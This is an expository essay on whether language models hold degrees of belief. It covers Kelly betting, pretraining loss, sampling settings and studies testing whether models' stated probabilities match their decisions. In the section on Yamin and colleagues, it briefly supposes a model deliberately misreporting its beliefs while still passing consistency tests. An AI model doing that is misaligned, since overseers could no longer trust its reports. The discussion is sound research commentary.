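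The faster a player's capital grew, the fewer bits per character the text contained for that player. Players' results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, compared with 4.75 for someone with no idea what comes next. Teahan and Cleary report 1.25 for a weighted average of everyone's stakes. *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) gives the experiment's estimate as 1.34. At 1.90 bits, capital grows about sevenfold with each character. Even the least successful player would have turned a dollar into more than 10⁶⁰ dollars, so the winnings must have been notional.

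To see how best to play, suppose Anna tries a simpler game with only four letters, A, E, I and O. It pays four times whatever she stakes on the right letter. She is 70 per cent confident that the next letter is E, and 10 per cent confident of each of the others.

| Stake on E | Stake on each other letter | Capital multiplied by, if E | Capital multiplied by, if not E | Average multiplier | Growth per bet (bits) |
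|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 10% | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.08 | 0.64 |
| 91% | 3% | 3.64 | 0.12 | 2.58 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | Ruin |

Staking everything on E gives the best average result for a single bet, but Anna would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. If she keeps reinvesting, her capital after many bets is the product of all the multipliers, so what matters is the average of their logarithms. When she stakes in proportion to her credences, this is

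0.7 × log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.64

A growth rate of 1 bit would double her money with each bet. At 0.64 bits, a hundred bets in which E came up 70 times would multiply her money by about 2⁶⁴.

Cover and Thomas prove that no other division of the stakes does better. Let pᵢ be the credence in letter i, bᵢ the share of capital staked on it and oᵢ the payout per unit staked. The growth rate can be written as

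Σ pᵢ log oᵢ − H(p) − D(p‖b)

Here H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the credences, and D(p‖b) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/bᵢ) measures how far the stakes are from the credences. Only D(p‖b) depends on the stakes. It is zero when the stakes equal the credences and positive otherwise, so proportional stakes give the fastest growth. In Anna's game the first term is 2 and the entropy is 1.36, so the fastest growth rate is 0.64.

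The physicist John Kelly published this result in 1956, and gamblers call the strategy Kelly betting. You can use it to read a player's credences off their stakes, but only if the player wants their capital to grow as fast as possible. Someone who wanted the highest average payoff from one bet would put everything on E, whether their credence in it was 0.4 or 0.9. According to *KellyBench* (2026), a test of AI systems in betting markets, the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the amount given by Kelly's formula, because his estimates might be wrong.

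### The same formula in training

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers run the model on an enormous collection of text and score its probability for each token that actually comes next. The score is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes the total over all the texts as

L = −Σᵢ Σₖ log p(token k of text i, given the tokens before it)

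If a model gives E, A, I and O the same probabilities as Anna, its loss is 0.51 bits when E comes next and 3.32 bits when another letter does. The average is 1.36 bits if the probabilities are accurate. At 4-for-1 odds, a gambler who divided all their money among the letters in proportion to the model's probabilities would gain 2 bits minus the loss on every letter, so the distribution with the lowest loss also gives the fastest growth. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) defines Kelly betting as maximising the expected logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, which is the logarithmic loss with its sign reversed.

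But a good score does not show that anyone is betting, or even that the probabilities express beliefs. Teahan and Cleary's program counted which characters had followed each short string of letters and combined the counts into probabilities. After processing other books by the same biographer, it scored 1.73 bits per character on Cover and King's passage, within the range of the human players, yet it would be odd to say that a table of counts had beliefs about Jefferson.

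Betting and pretraining also differ in how the penalty works. A gambler compares ways of dividing the money and picks one for what it is likely to earn. In pretraining, the model produces a distribution and a separate algorithm, the optimiser, calculates the loss. As Keeling and Street (2024) describe in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. Nothing in this process requires the model to compare the loss from putting 0.7 on a token with the loss from putting 0.8 on it, or to have anything to gain from a lower loss.

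In this respect, pretraining is more like forming an opinion than placing a bet. Many of Anna's opinions about the weather presumably come from past surprises, which changed her expectations without her choosing it. Her credences and the model's distribution both result from correcting errors, whereas her stakes also depend on what she wants now.

After training, even the penalty is gone. The weights no longer change, and nobody stakes anything on the next token. There is usually no right answer to score the probabilities against either, because the rest of the text doesn't exist until the program writes it.

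### From a forecast to a written word

A pretrained model's distribution is a forecast of how a text like this one would continue. What the program writes also depends on how it picks tokens. The model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the program converts the logits x₁ to xₙ into probabilities with the formula

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / (e^(x₁/T) + … + e^(xₙ/T))

T is the temperature, which a user or developer sets. Lowering it shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. If a model gives E a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1, the program writes the four letters at the following rates.

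| Setting | E | Each other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 18% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 2% |
| Always the likeliest letter | 100% | 0 |

Another common setting, top-p sampling, restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, only the letter E is left in this example.

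So a program can write the same letter every time even when the model's forecast for it is 0.7. Similarly, if Anna had to write down the next letter instead of betting on it, she would presumably write E every time while remaining 70 per cent confident. The model's forecast and the program's chance of writing E are equal only if the program samples at a temperature of 1 without excluding any options. Keeling and Street suggest that these are the least arbitrary settings for finding a model's credences, because training typically uses a temperature of 1. Choosing a different temperature affects what the program writes, but not the model's logits for a given text.

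### What each view implies

If the distribution is a set of credences, the obvious candidates for their objects are propositions about which token comes next. Suppose a pretrained model is continuing the diary of a man who thinks the earth is flat. After "I am certain that the earth is", it assigns "flat" a probability of 0.9. That is a sensible forecast of the diary, but it would be a bad estimate of the probability that the earth is flat.

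Many researchers nevertheless treat the probability of "Yes" in answer to a question as the model's credence in the proposition the question is about. Keeling and Street examine several versions of this idea. Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.2, "No" 0.2, "Probably" 0.08 and "triangle" 0.02. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.5, but "Sure" means the same thing here, and adding it gives 0.7. Since "triangle" isn't an answer, one might also divide by the total for the clear answers ("Yes", "Sure" and "No"), which gives 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. This ignores "Probably", which does express an attitude to rain, and there is no obvious way to combine an 8 per cent chance of writing "Probably" with the degree of confidence the word conveys.

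For Ramsey, a degree of belief is a readiness to act. A pretrained model has a stable disposition, which nobody chose, to give E a probability of 0.7 after certain text, and it keeps this disposition even when it isn't running. But the traveller's readiness to walk across a field also depended on how much he valued reaching the right place, and a probability distribution alone doesn't include values. A phone keyboard adds something like values if its programmer sets it to suggest a word only when the model's probability for that word is above one half, because this threshold balances the time a good suggestion saves against the nuisance of a bad one. The model's probability then guides the keyboard's behaviour somewhat as a credence does, and it is about what the user will type next.

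De Finetti's betting scheme treats a probability as the price of a ticket. The formula that turns logits into probabilities makes them positive and makes them add up to 1, so the prices of tickets on a single next token are coherent, and nobody could build a Dutch book from them. Prices for tickets on rain may not be coherent, because, as Keeling and Street point out, models give different probabilities for differently worded questions with the same meaning. If "Will it rain?" led to a price of 70 pence and "Is it true that it will rain?" to a price of 60, a bookmaker could sell the model a £1 ticket at the first price, buy it back at the second and keep 10 pence.

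The version with a penalty fits pretraining better. If the number announced under the penalty is the credence, a model in training has credences about the next token. On the more moderate reading, it keeps them after training, because it would give the same numbers if the penalty came back. But it does not choose them. Anna had a reason to switch from 0.7 to 1 when the penalty changed from the squared distance from the truth to the plain distance, whereas a finished model would give 0.7 under both penalties unless it was trained further.

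On the primitivist view, a model, like the monk, might have opinions without wanting anything or having anything at stake. A primitivist will look for a state inside the model that responds to evidence and helps explain what the model does, and will treat the distribution as possible evidence of that state. Keeling and Street think such states plausibly exist but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train small networks, called probes, to classify sentences as true or false from a model's internal activity with better-than-chance accuracy. Keeling and Street reply that this activity might carry information about truth without being a belief, or might be a belief that does not come in degrees. If the model does have credences in propositions such as that it will rain, it does not choose them, just as Ruth does not choose hers.

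An interpretationist asks which beliefs and desires make the best sense of everything the model does. The simplest account of the diary is that the model expects the word "flat", not that it believes the earth is flat. The best interpretation may still include beliefs about the world, if they explain how the model predicts so many different kinds of text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of assuming that, because pretraining rewards only token prediction, a model can do nothing else. For an interpretationist, then, the distribution may express credences about the next token and provide indirect evidence of other credences. But there is little reason to say that the model chose its probabilities for their consequences, since the same text produces the same probabilities whatever the consequences are.

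The argument about predicting one's own choices applies once the model writes its own text. At a temperature of 1, the probability of E is then also the chance that the program will write E. Levi held that people should not assign probabilities to options they are still deciding between. If the model were deciding which letter to write, he would deny that 0.7 was its credence about what it would write. But a pretrained model runs the same computation whether the earlier text came from a book or from its own output, and nothing suggests that it deliberates in one case and predicts in the other. If the 0.7 is a credence, it is about how the text continues, and it is also the chance of the model's own next letter only because a sampler picks letters according to the model's probabilities.

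With the sampler connected, the model is in a similar position to Bob at the chasm, whose chance of success equalled his confidence. Its expected logarithmic loss would equal the entropy of its distribution, which is zero if the model is certain of any one letter. Pretraining does not push the model toward certainty about an arbitrary letter, because the text it is scored on does not depend on its output.

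### Would the output change if its consequences did?

None of these views treats a pretrained model's distribution as a choice. Two groups, mainly at DeepMind, have proposed tests that do not depend on a theory of credence. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives the mouse a chance of

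0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

of finding the cheese, and going left gives it a chance of 0.3. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that learns of the change will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

A thermostat also fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would work that way, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a reward. They conclude that the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it can no longer adapt.

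If someone connects a pretrained model to a garden sprinkler so that writing "Yes" turns on the water, the probability of "Yes" stays the same, even though the word now has a new effect. The finished model therefore fails the test. It is less clear whether pretraining as a whole fails too. Some reinforcement learning systems include a critic, which forecasts how much reward an action will bring. Kenton and colleagues classify the critic's forecasts as decisions because training adapts them to match the actual reward. By that standard, the forecasts made in pretraining are decisions too, and their goal is accuracy. But training adapts them to how texts continue, not to any effects of the forecasts themselves.

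The test is harder to apply when the text the model reads describes the change. People can learn about a change by being told, and Kenton and colleagues count this kind of adaptation when they classify humans as agents. If the text explains that writing "Yes" will soak the guests at a garden party, the model's probability for "Yes" may well drop. With a pretrained model this is weak evidence of choice, because the model may be forecasting that a character in a story who heard the same warning would probably avoid saying "Yes".

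*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what a model infers from its own output. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and a model learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is. When the model reads that the expert has opened box 1, it should be certain that the prize is there. When the model has to pick a box without knowing where the prize is, it gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one by a random draw. If the draw selects box 1 and the model treats this as the expert's choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. The correct probability is still 0.5, because the draw doesn't depend on where the prize is.

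Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. To avoid it, a system has to treat its own outputs as interventions, which can change what happens next but are not evidence of what was already true. People usually make this distinction without effort. If Anna picks a box by tossing a coin, her choice doesn't make her more confident that it contains the prize.

Pretrained models tend to mistake their own output for evidence of what a writer knew, because the text they learn from was written by people who often knew more than the text had so far revealed. If the sampler draws "90" for the chance of rain when "70" was more likely, the model continues as if the writer had a reason for saying 90. It treats its own output as part of a text it is reading, which fits the description of it as a forecaster. Training can change this. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024)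 describes a task with a row of levers, where the experts knew the whole code but a model learning from them could infer only the settings of the first ten. Further training on the model's own attempts made this mistake less common for the remaining levers.

Passing Ortega's test would not prove that a system chooses its outputs, since a program could keep them separate from its evidence and still pick them at random. Ortega's test checks whether the system draws conclusions from its own outputs that would be justified only if someone else had produced them, while the other test checks whether the outputs depend on their expected effects.

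### Predictor or actor

The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a pretrained model is a simulator. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) summarises the idea that such a model can produce any of the characters in its training data but has no identity of its own. On this view, a model can write as a diarist who believes that the earth is flat, and then as an astronomer, without being committed to what either believes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar picture, in which users get useful work from a predictor by controlling the text it continues.

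The main argument for this picture comes from pretraining, where, as Asvin G. and Lindsey note, the model never encounters the consequences of its outputs and so has no incentive to take them into account. The diary example supports the same conclusion, because if the word "flat" were the model's own assertion, the model would be asserting the opposite a moment later in the astronomer's voice.

On the opposite view, every token a model writes is an action. Reinforcement learning has standard terms for this, calling whatever a program outputs an "action" and the distribution over its outputs a "policy". A sampled token also has effects, since it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token, and people may read it and act on it. Calling the output a prediction can hide these effects, and it is strange to speak of predicting a text that will exist only because of the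 prediction.

Having effects is not enough to make something a choice, however, since the sprinkler came on without changing the probability of "Yes". The simulator picture seems more accurate for a model that has only been pretrained, provided that "prediction" means a forecast of how such a text would continue if somebody else had written it. The sampler turns that forecast into behaviour. Whether the picture also fits chatbots depends on how they are trained after pretraining.

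### After pretraining

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by training it further on the replies of one character, the assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict text, in this case examples of good replies. They then often train it on pairs of better and worse replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or program grades them, and training makes replies like the high-graded ones more likely.

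Grading an answer has a different effect from scoring a forecast. Suppose a model faces many similar yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and "Yes" is right 70 per cent of the time. Let s be the chance that it writes "Yes". With the logarithmic loss, the best value of s is 0.7. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer, its expected score is

0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

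This is highest when s is 1. A probability of 1 for "Yes" here means only that the model always gives the answer that is most often right, not that the model is certain. After enough training of this kind, the distribution stops being a forecast of text and becomes a rule for responding, which training has shaped according to the results of the responses. The process passes Kenton's test in a fuller sense than pretraining does, because changing which replies succeed would change the rule.

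Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs that the finished model has changed as well. They measured the entropy of next-token distributions in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms instead of base 2. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, the median was 0.02 nats when the model continued its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. An entropy of 0.02 nats means that one token has nearly all the probability, and 1.74 nats is about the entropy of a draw from six equally likely tokens.

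Because chat replies might be easier to predict than web pages, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The pretrained version of Llama showed no such difference. The difference was roughly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

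Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3. The model first responded differently to its own text after supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on pairs of replies extended this effect to other text, and reinforcement learning then increased it modestly. So the model did not need to learn from the consequences of its own replies for the effect to appear. They suggest that repeated training on a single character may be enough, because it makes the model more confident in that role, and unsurprising text then increases that confidence.

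They read these results as a move from simulation towards what they call enaction, in which a model treats its outputs as its own actions. Bob's case shows why a system that did this might become nearly certain of its next word. But low entropy is ambiguous evidence of choice, because a model that took its own words as evidence, as in the box example, would also become more certain as it went on. Recognising a text as one's own is a step towards treating it as an intervention, but it is not the same thing, and measuring entropy does not distinguish the two. More suggestively, they also find that when a question allows many topics, chat models have largely settled on one before writing the first word, while pretrained models have not. Forcing the reply to begin with a different topic raises the entropy. This looks more like a plan than a forecast, although a plan can come from habit as well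 as from weighing alternatives.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the probabilities of a model's possible moves change as it reasons. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then one of four words: left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced an immediate answer and recorded the probabilities of the four words. The probability of the move the model eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced answer followed the inserted text.

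An early probability of 0.35 for "left" resembles Anna's leaning towards the concert while she was still deciding, which was partly a prediction of her choice and partly a stage in making it. It is not a credence that the goal lies to the left. Of all the next-token probabilities in this section, early ones like this are the most plausibly part of a choice.

In the same experiment, Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves which squares it valued. They then calculated how much less value each move had than the best move given those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves fitted the estimated beliefs better. But those beliefs were vaguer after reasoning, as the probes identified the model's exact position in 13.1 per cent of test cases, down from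 34.8 per cent.

These figures depend on the inferred values, which predicted only 45.2 per cent of the model's moves in new positions after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Part of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values. In three cases, the model also moved into a wall, although it answered correctly in a separate test that the way was blocked. On a strict reading of Ramsey, it did not believe that the wall was there, since it was not prepared to act accordingly. An interpretationist can say instead that it had the information but failed to use it at that moment, as people do when they push a door marked "pull". The separate question may also have caused the difference by directing the model's attention to the wall.

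All these decisions were made on one map, and the four words always had the same effects. An experimenter could apply Kenton's test directly by telling the model that "left" now moves it right and checking whether the probabilities of "left" and "right" swap.

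## A chatbot that states a probability and is then offered a bet

The researchers who ran the grid experiment had to infer from the model's moves what it valued. With a chatbot, researchers can ask for a probability in words and then spell out the payoffs of a choice. Suppose a chatbot reads the medical profile of a 70-year-old man and writes that he has a 25 per cent chance of chronic kidney disease. In a fresh conversation, someone shows it the same profile and offers a bet that wins 4 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. With a credence of 0.25, the expected gain is

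0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25

so the chatbot should accept. If it declines, it may have no credence for the 25 per cent to express. It may also have one that its answer to the bet does not reflect, as the puritan did.

### Asking, counting and reading off

Keeling and Street describe three ways researchers measure a model's confidence. They can ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and accept the stated probability. They can ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers, so that 95 answers of "David Fincher" suggest a credence of about 0.95. Or they can look up the probability of an answer such as "True" in the next-token distribution. These methods can disagree, since a model could write "75%" and still name Fincher every time.

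Keeling and Street argue that when researchers talk about a model's confidence, they generally mean it literally. The term cannot be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers describe models as confident about films and diseases, not just about which word comes next. Many researchers also want models to be honest, not merely to produce useful numbers, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if there is a fact about how confident the model is.

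Such claims are therefore meaningful, but they may all be false. Keeling and Street argue that even if models do have credences, the three methods may fail to find them. They object that the probability a model states depends partly on random sampling. Asking many times averages out the randomness, but nobody has described a mechanism that would make the spread of answers match a credence.

The point about luck seems weak by itself. People also give different numbers when asked twice, and a noisy instrument can still be informative. The missing mechanism is a more serious problem, because a hundred consistent answers could come from a habit of wording. Keeling and Street also remark that anyone who thought of credences as patterns in choices would look for consistent choices rather than reports, as several groups have since done.

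### Sixteen questions about one patient

The largest of these experiments is in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who is a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

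Each model answered sixteen questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, each in a different format: a number, one of five ranges, and a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve stated, in three different ways, when or why to act.

| Stated threshold | Stated costs | Stated bet |
|---|---|---|
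| Act if the probability is at least 33.3% | A missed case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm | Win 2 or lose 1 |
| At least 20% | 4 times as bad | Win 4 or lose 1 |
| At least 10% | 9 times as bad | Win 9 or lose 1 |
| At least 5% | 19 times as bad | Win 19 or lose 1 |

The three instructions in each row call for the same decision. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 has a positive expected gain when pr is greater than 1 − p, which means that

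p > 1/(r + 1)

Accepting the bet is equivalent to paying 1 point for a ticket that pays r + 1 points if it wins, so 1/(r + 1) is also the ticket's price as a share of the prize. The same calculation applies to losses. If screening a healthy patient is a loss of 1, missing a sick one is a loss of r, and p is the probability that the patient is sick, then screening is better when pr exceeds 1 − p.

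Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number could account for all sixteen answers. They assume that each case has a latent belief, z, between 0 and 1, and that the stated probability scatters around it. For each decision, the odds that the model acts depend on how the odds of z compare with the odds at some threshold t:

odds of acting = ( [z/(1 − z)] ÷ [t/(1 − t)] )ᵇ

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and z is one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. The ratio of the second odds to the first is 2. If b is 2, the odds of acting are 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance. If b is 10, they are about 1,000 to 1. So a model with a high b almost always follows its threshold, while one with a low b is often inconsistent when z is near the threshold.

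They estimated t and b for each question. For each case they had set aside, they then inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. The score was how often the predictions correctly ordered a pair of cases that the model had answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for the weaker ones.

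With the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could also fit the formula to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and accurately predict decisions in the third. Allowing two latent numbers instead of one did not help. The stated probability was a good measure of the latent belief. For the best models, using that answer alone gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that came from using all the other answers together.

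These results are good evidence that the strongest models' choices match what they say, at least in decisions of this form. They are weaker evidence about why the two match. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model could work out a rough probability each time and compare it with the threshold. A person could do the same, and so could a spreadsheet that calculated a risk from the patient's age and medical history and then applied the stated rule.

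### When the choice is called a bet

A model's fitted threshold is the level of belief at which it is equally likely to act or not. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have a fitted threshold of 0.2 whenever the prompt implied 20 per cent. Smolin and Wilder compare three of the nine models in detail. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the implied thresholds, and the wording made little difference to it. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B strayed further, and their thresholds shifted with the wording. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the action as a bet.

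Suppose a weak model recommends screening when its latent belief is at least 0.2 but accepts the equivalent bet only when that belief is at least 0.35. For the man with a 25 per cent chance of kidney disease, it would recommend screening and decline the bet. An observer who saw only the screening decision would infer a credence of at least 0.2, and one who saw only the refusal would infer a credence below 0.2. If credences were betting rates, the second observer would be right and the stated 25 per cent would be a mistake. But the model's stated probabilities, screening decisions and betting decisions rise and fall together from patient to patient, which suggests that they draw on the same information and that the word "bet" changes how the model uses it.

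Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since risk aversion would have a similar effect, and reluctance to recommend gambling on someone's illness might too. They suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities, so that a stated figure gives the right direction but not an exact value.

### Betting against a stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, report much worse results. They asked seven models about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured their confidence, both from stated probabilities and from next-token probabilities. They then showed the models the site's probability as a market price and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event 0.7 when the price is 0.4 should bet that it will happen. Even the most consistent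 model bet on the side its confidence favoured no more than 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against it more than half the time.

The models could mostly do the arithmetic. In a preliminary test, Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at a price of 0.25 for heads. Someone with $100 who wants the highest average winnings should stake all of it on heads. Under Kelly's formula, someone who values money by its logarithm should stake a third of it. GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5 gave both answers exactly.

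A model that bet on one side when told to maximise its average winnings usually bet on the same side when told to value money by its logarithm. The bets were therefore not random, but the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured beforehand did not guide them.

One possible explanation is the market price, which the models were shown only when betting. Like the stranger's offer to Anna, the price is evidence about the event. A model that started at 0.7 and saw a price of 0.4 might reasonably lower its estimate to 0.5. It should then bet less, but still on the event happening, because any estimate between 0.4 and 0.7 is above the price. Adjusting toward the price therefore explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side. It could explain some of the latter if the model's estimate moved so close to the price that a slight error decided which side it bet on.

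Pal and colleagues found looser mismatches in two other tests. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should defend the answers it is confident in and give up the others more readily. GPT-4o did this fairly well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller models.

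### Information that the number leaves out

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that make no assumptions about a model's preferences. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of disease for each of a hundred patients. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 have it, and not in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. Thirty of the hundred are ill, so the stated probability is accurate. But half of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with a sixth of the rest, so its decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out. This could not happen if the stated probability were everything the model believed about a patient's chances, whatever weight it gave to a wrong diagnosis.

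In the test, a language model gives its probability in one conversation and its decision in another. Unlike a person, it has no memory of the first conversation, so asking for the probability cannot influence the decision.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings on four sets of medical cases. In all sixteen combinations of model and dataset, knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of the illness. The improvement was small for the stronger models. The prediction error fell by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

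A second test checks whether a model is more likely to treat the patient as ill when it states a higher probability of illness. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly passed, six showed no clear reversal, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, failed.

Passing both tests means only that a nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have behaved as the model did. Yamin and colleagues compare this to failing to disprove a report, and note that a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass. In a related study, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) found that the models they tested behaved as if they gave probabilistic weight to features of the options, but had only limited ability to say which features drove their decisions.

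### Whether the results conflict

Wilder worked on both the medical study and the larger experiment with sixteen questions, and their results are compatible. Yamin and colleagues treat a single stated probability as the belief, so any randomness in the number counts against the model. Smolin and Wilder treat it as one of sixteen noisy signs of a belief. After accounting for the belief inferred from all the answers, they find that the decisions of highly capable models contain little further information about the outcome.

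Smolin and Wilder's results are harder to reconcile with those of Pal and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. A model scores well on Smolin and Wilder's main test only if its choices follow the order of its beliefs. Pal and colleagues require the choice to be on the correct side of a particular price. A model that always bet as if its stated probabilities were 20 percentage points lower would refuse to pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, even if it had given that event a 60 per cent chance. Its bets would still be perfectly predictable from its statements.

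The two studies also had no models in common. Smolin and Wilder used nine, and the strongest that Pal and colleagues tested were from 2024 and 2025. Among Smolin and Wilder's models, the more capable ones were more coherent, so newer models would probably bet against themselves less often. But in Pal and colleagues' data, consistency correlated only moderately with how well a model did the task (0.51) and weakly with how well calibrated it was (0.17).

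The type of decision matters as well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models hard questions and announced that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose λ points, and declining to answer would score nothing. If c is the model's confidence in its answer, it should answer only when c − (1 − c)λ is at least zero, which means

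c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least about 91 per cent confident, and with a penalty of 100, about 99 per cent. Yet the models still answered almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, DeepSeek V3.2 stated an average confidence of 85 per cent when penalties were 10 or more, and its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence only 18 per cent of the time. A simple program that read the stated confidence and applied the formula would have avoided most of the losses.

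Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that training and public leaderboards favour models that always answer. That would help to explain why their models looked so much worse than Smolin and Wilder's, which only had to choose between two listed options, screening a patient or not, and did not have to overcome a strong tendency to answer.

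None of this requires a model's probabilities, taken together, to obey the laws of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often break those laws, while stronger models mostly obey them within a single conversation. Yamin and colleagues found that the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities were not necessarily the ones whose probabilities were most consistent with each other.

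Beliefs should also change correctly when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives the patient a 20 per cent chance of kidney disease before a test. It also estimates that the test is positive for 90 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy ones. After a positive result, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from such updates. Some ways of giving a model new evidence led to nearly exact Bayesian updates, and others to what looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task, from which Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions are wrong. If the test gives many false alarms, a model that moves from 20 to only 50 per cent may be closer to the truth than one that calculates correctly from its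 bad estimates.

People are often incoherent in this way, which doesn't show that they have no beliefs. But it means there may be no single probability to recover, and a model's answer will depend on which question someone asks and what the conversation already contains.

### Turning confidence up and down

All these studies compare outputs with other outputs. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, intervened inside a model. They first had four models answer a thousand factual questions with four options each, and recorded how confident each model was in its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

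Next they averaged Gemma 3 27B's internal activity over 25 questions on which it was confident and, separately, over 25 on which it was not. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction. Adding a small amount of activity in that direction made the model decline less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

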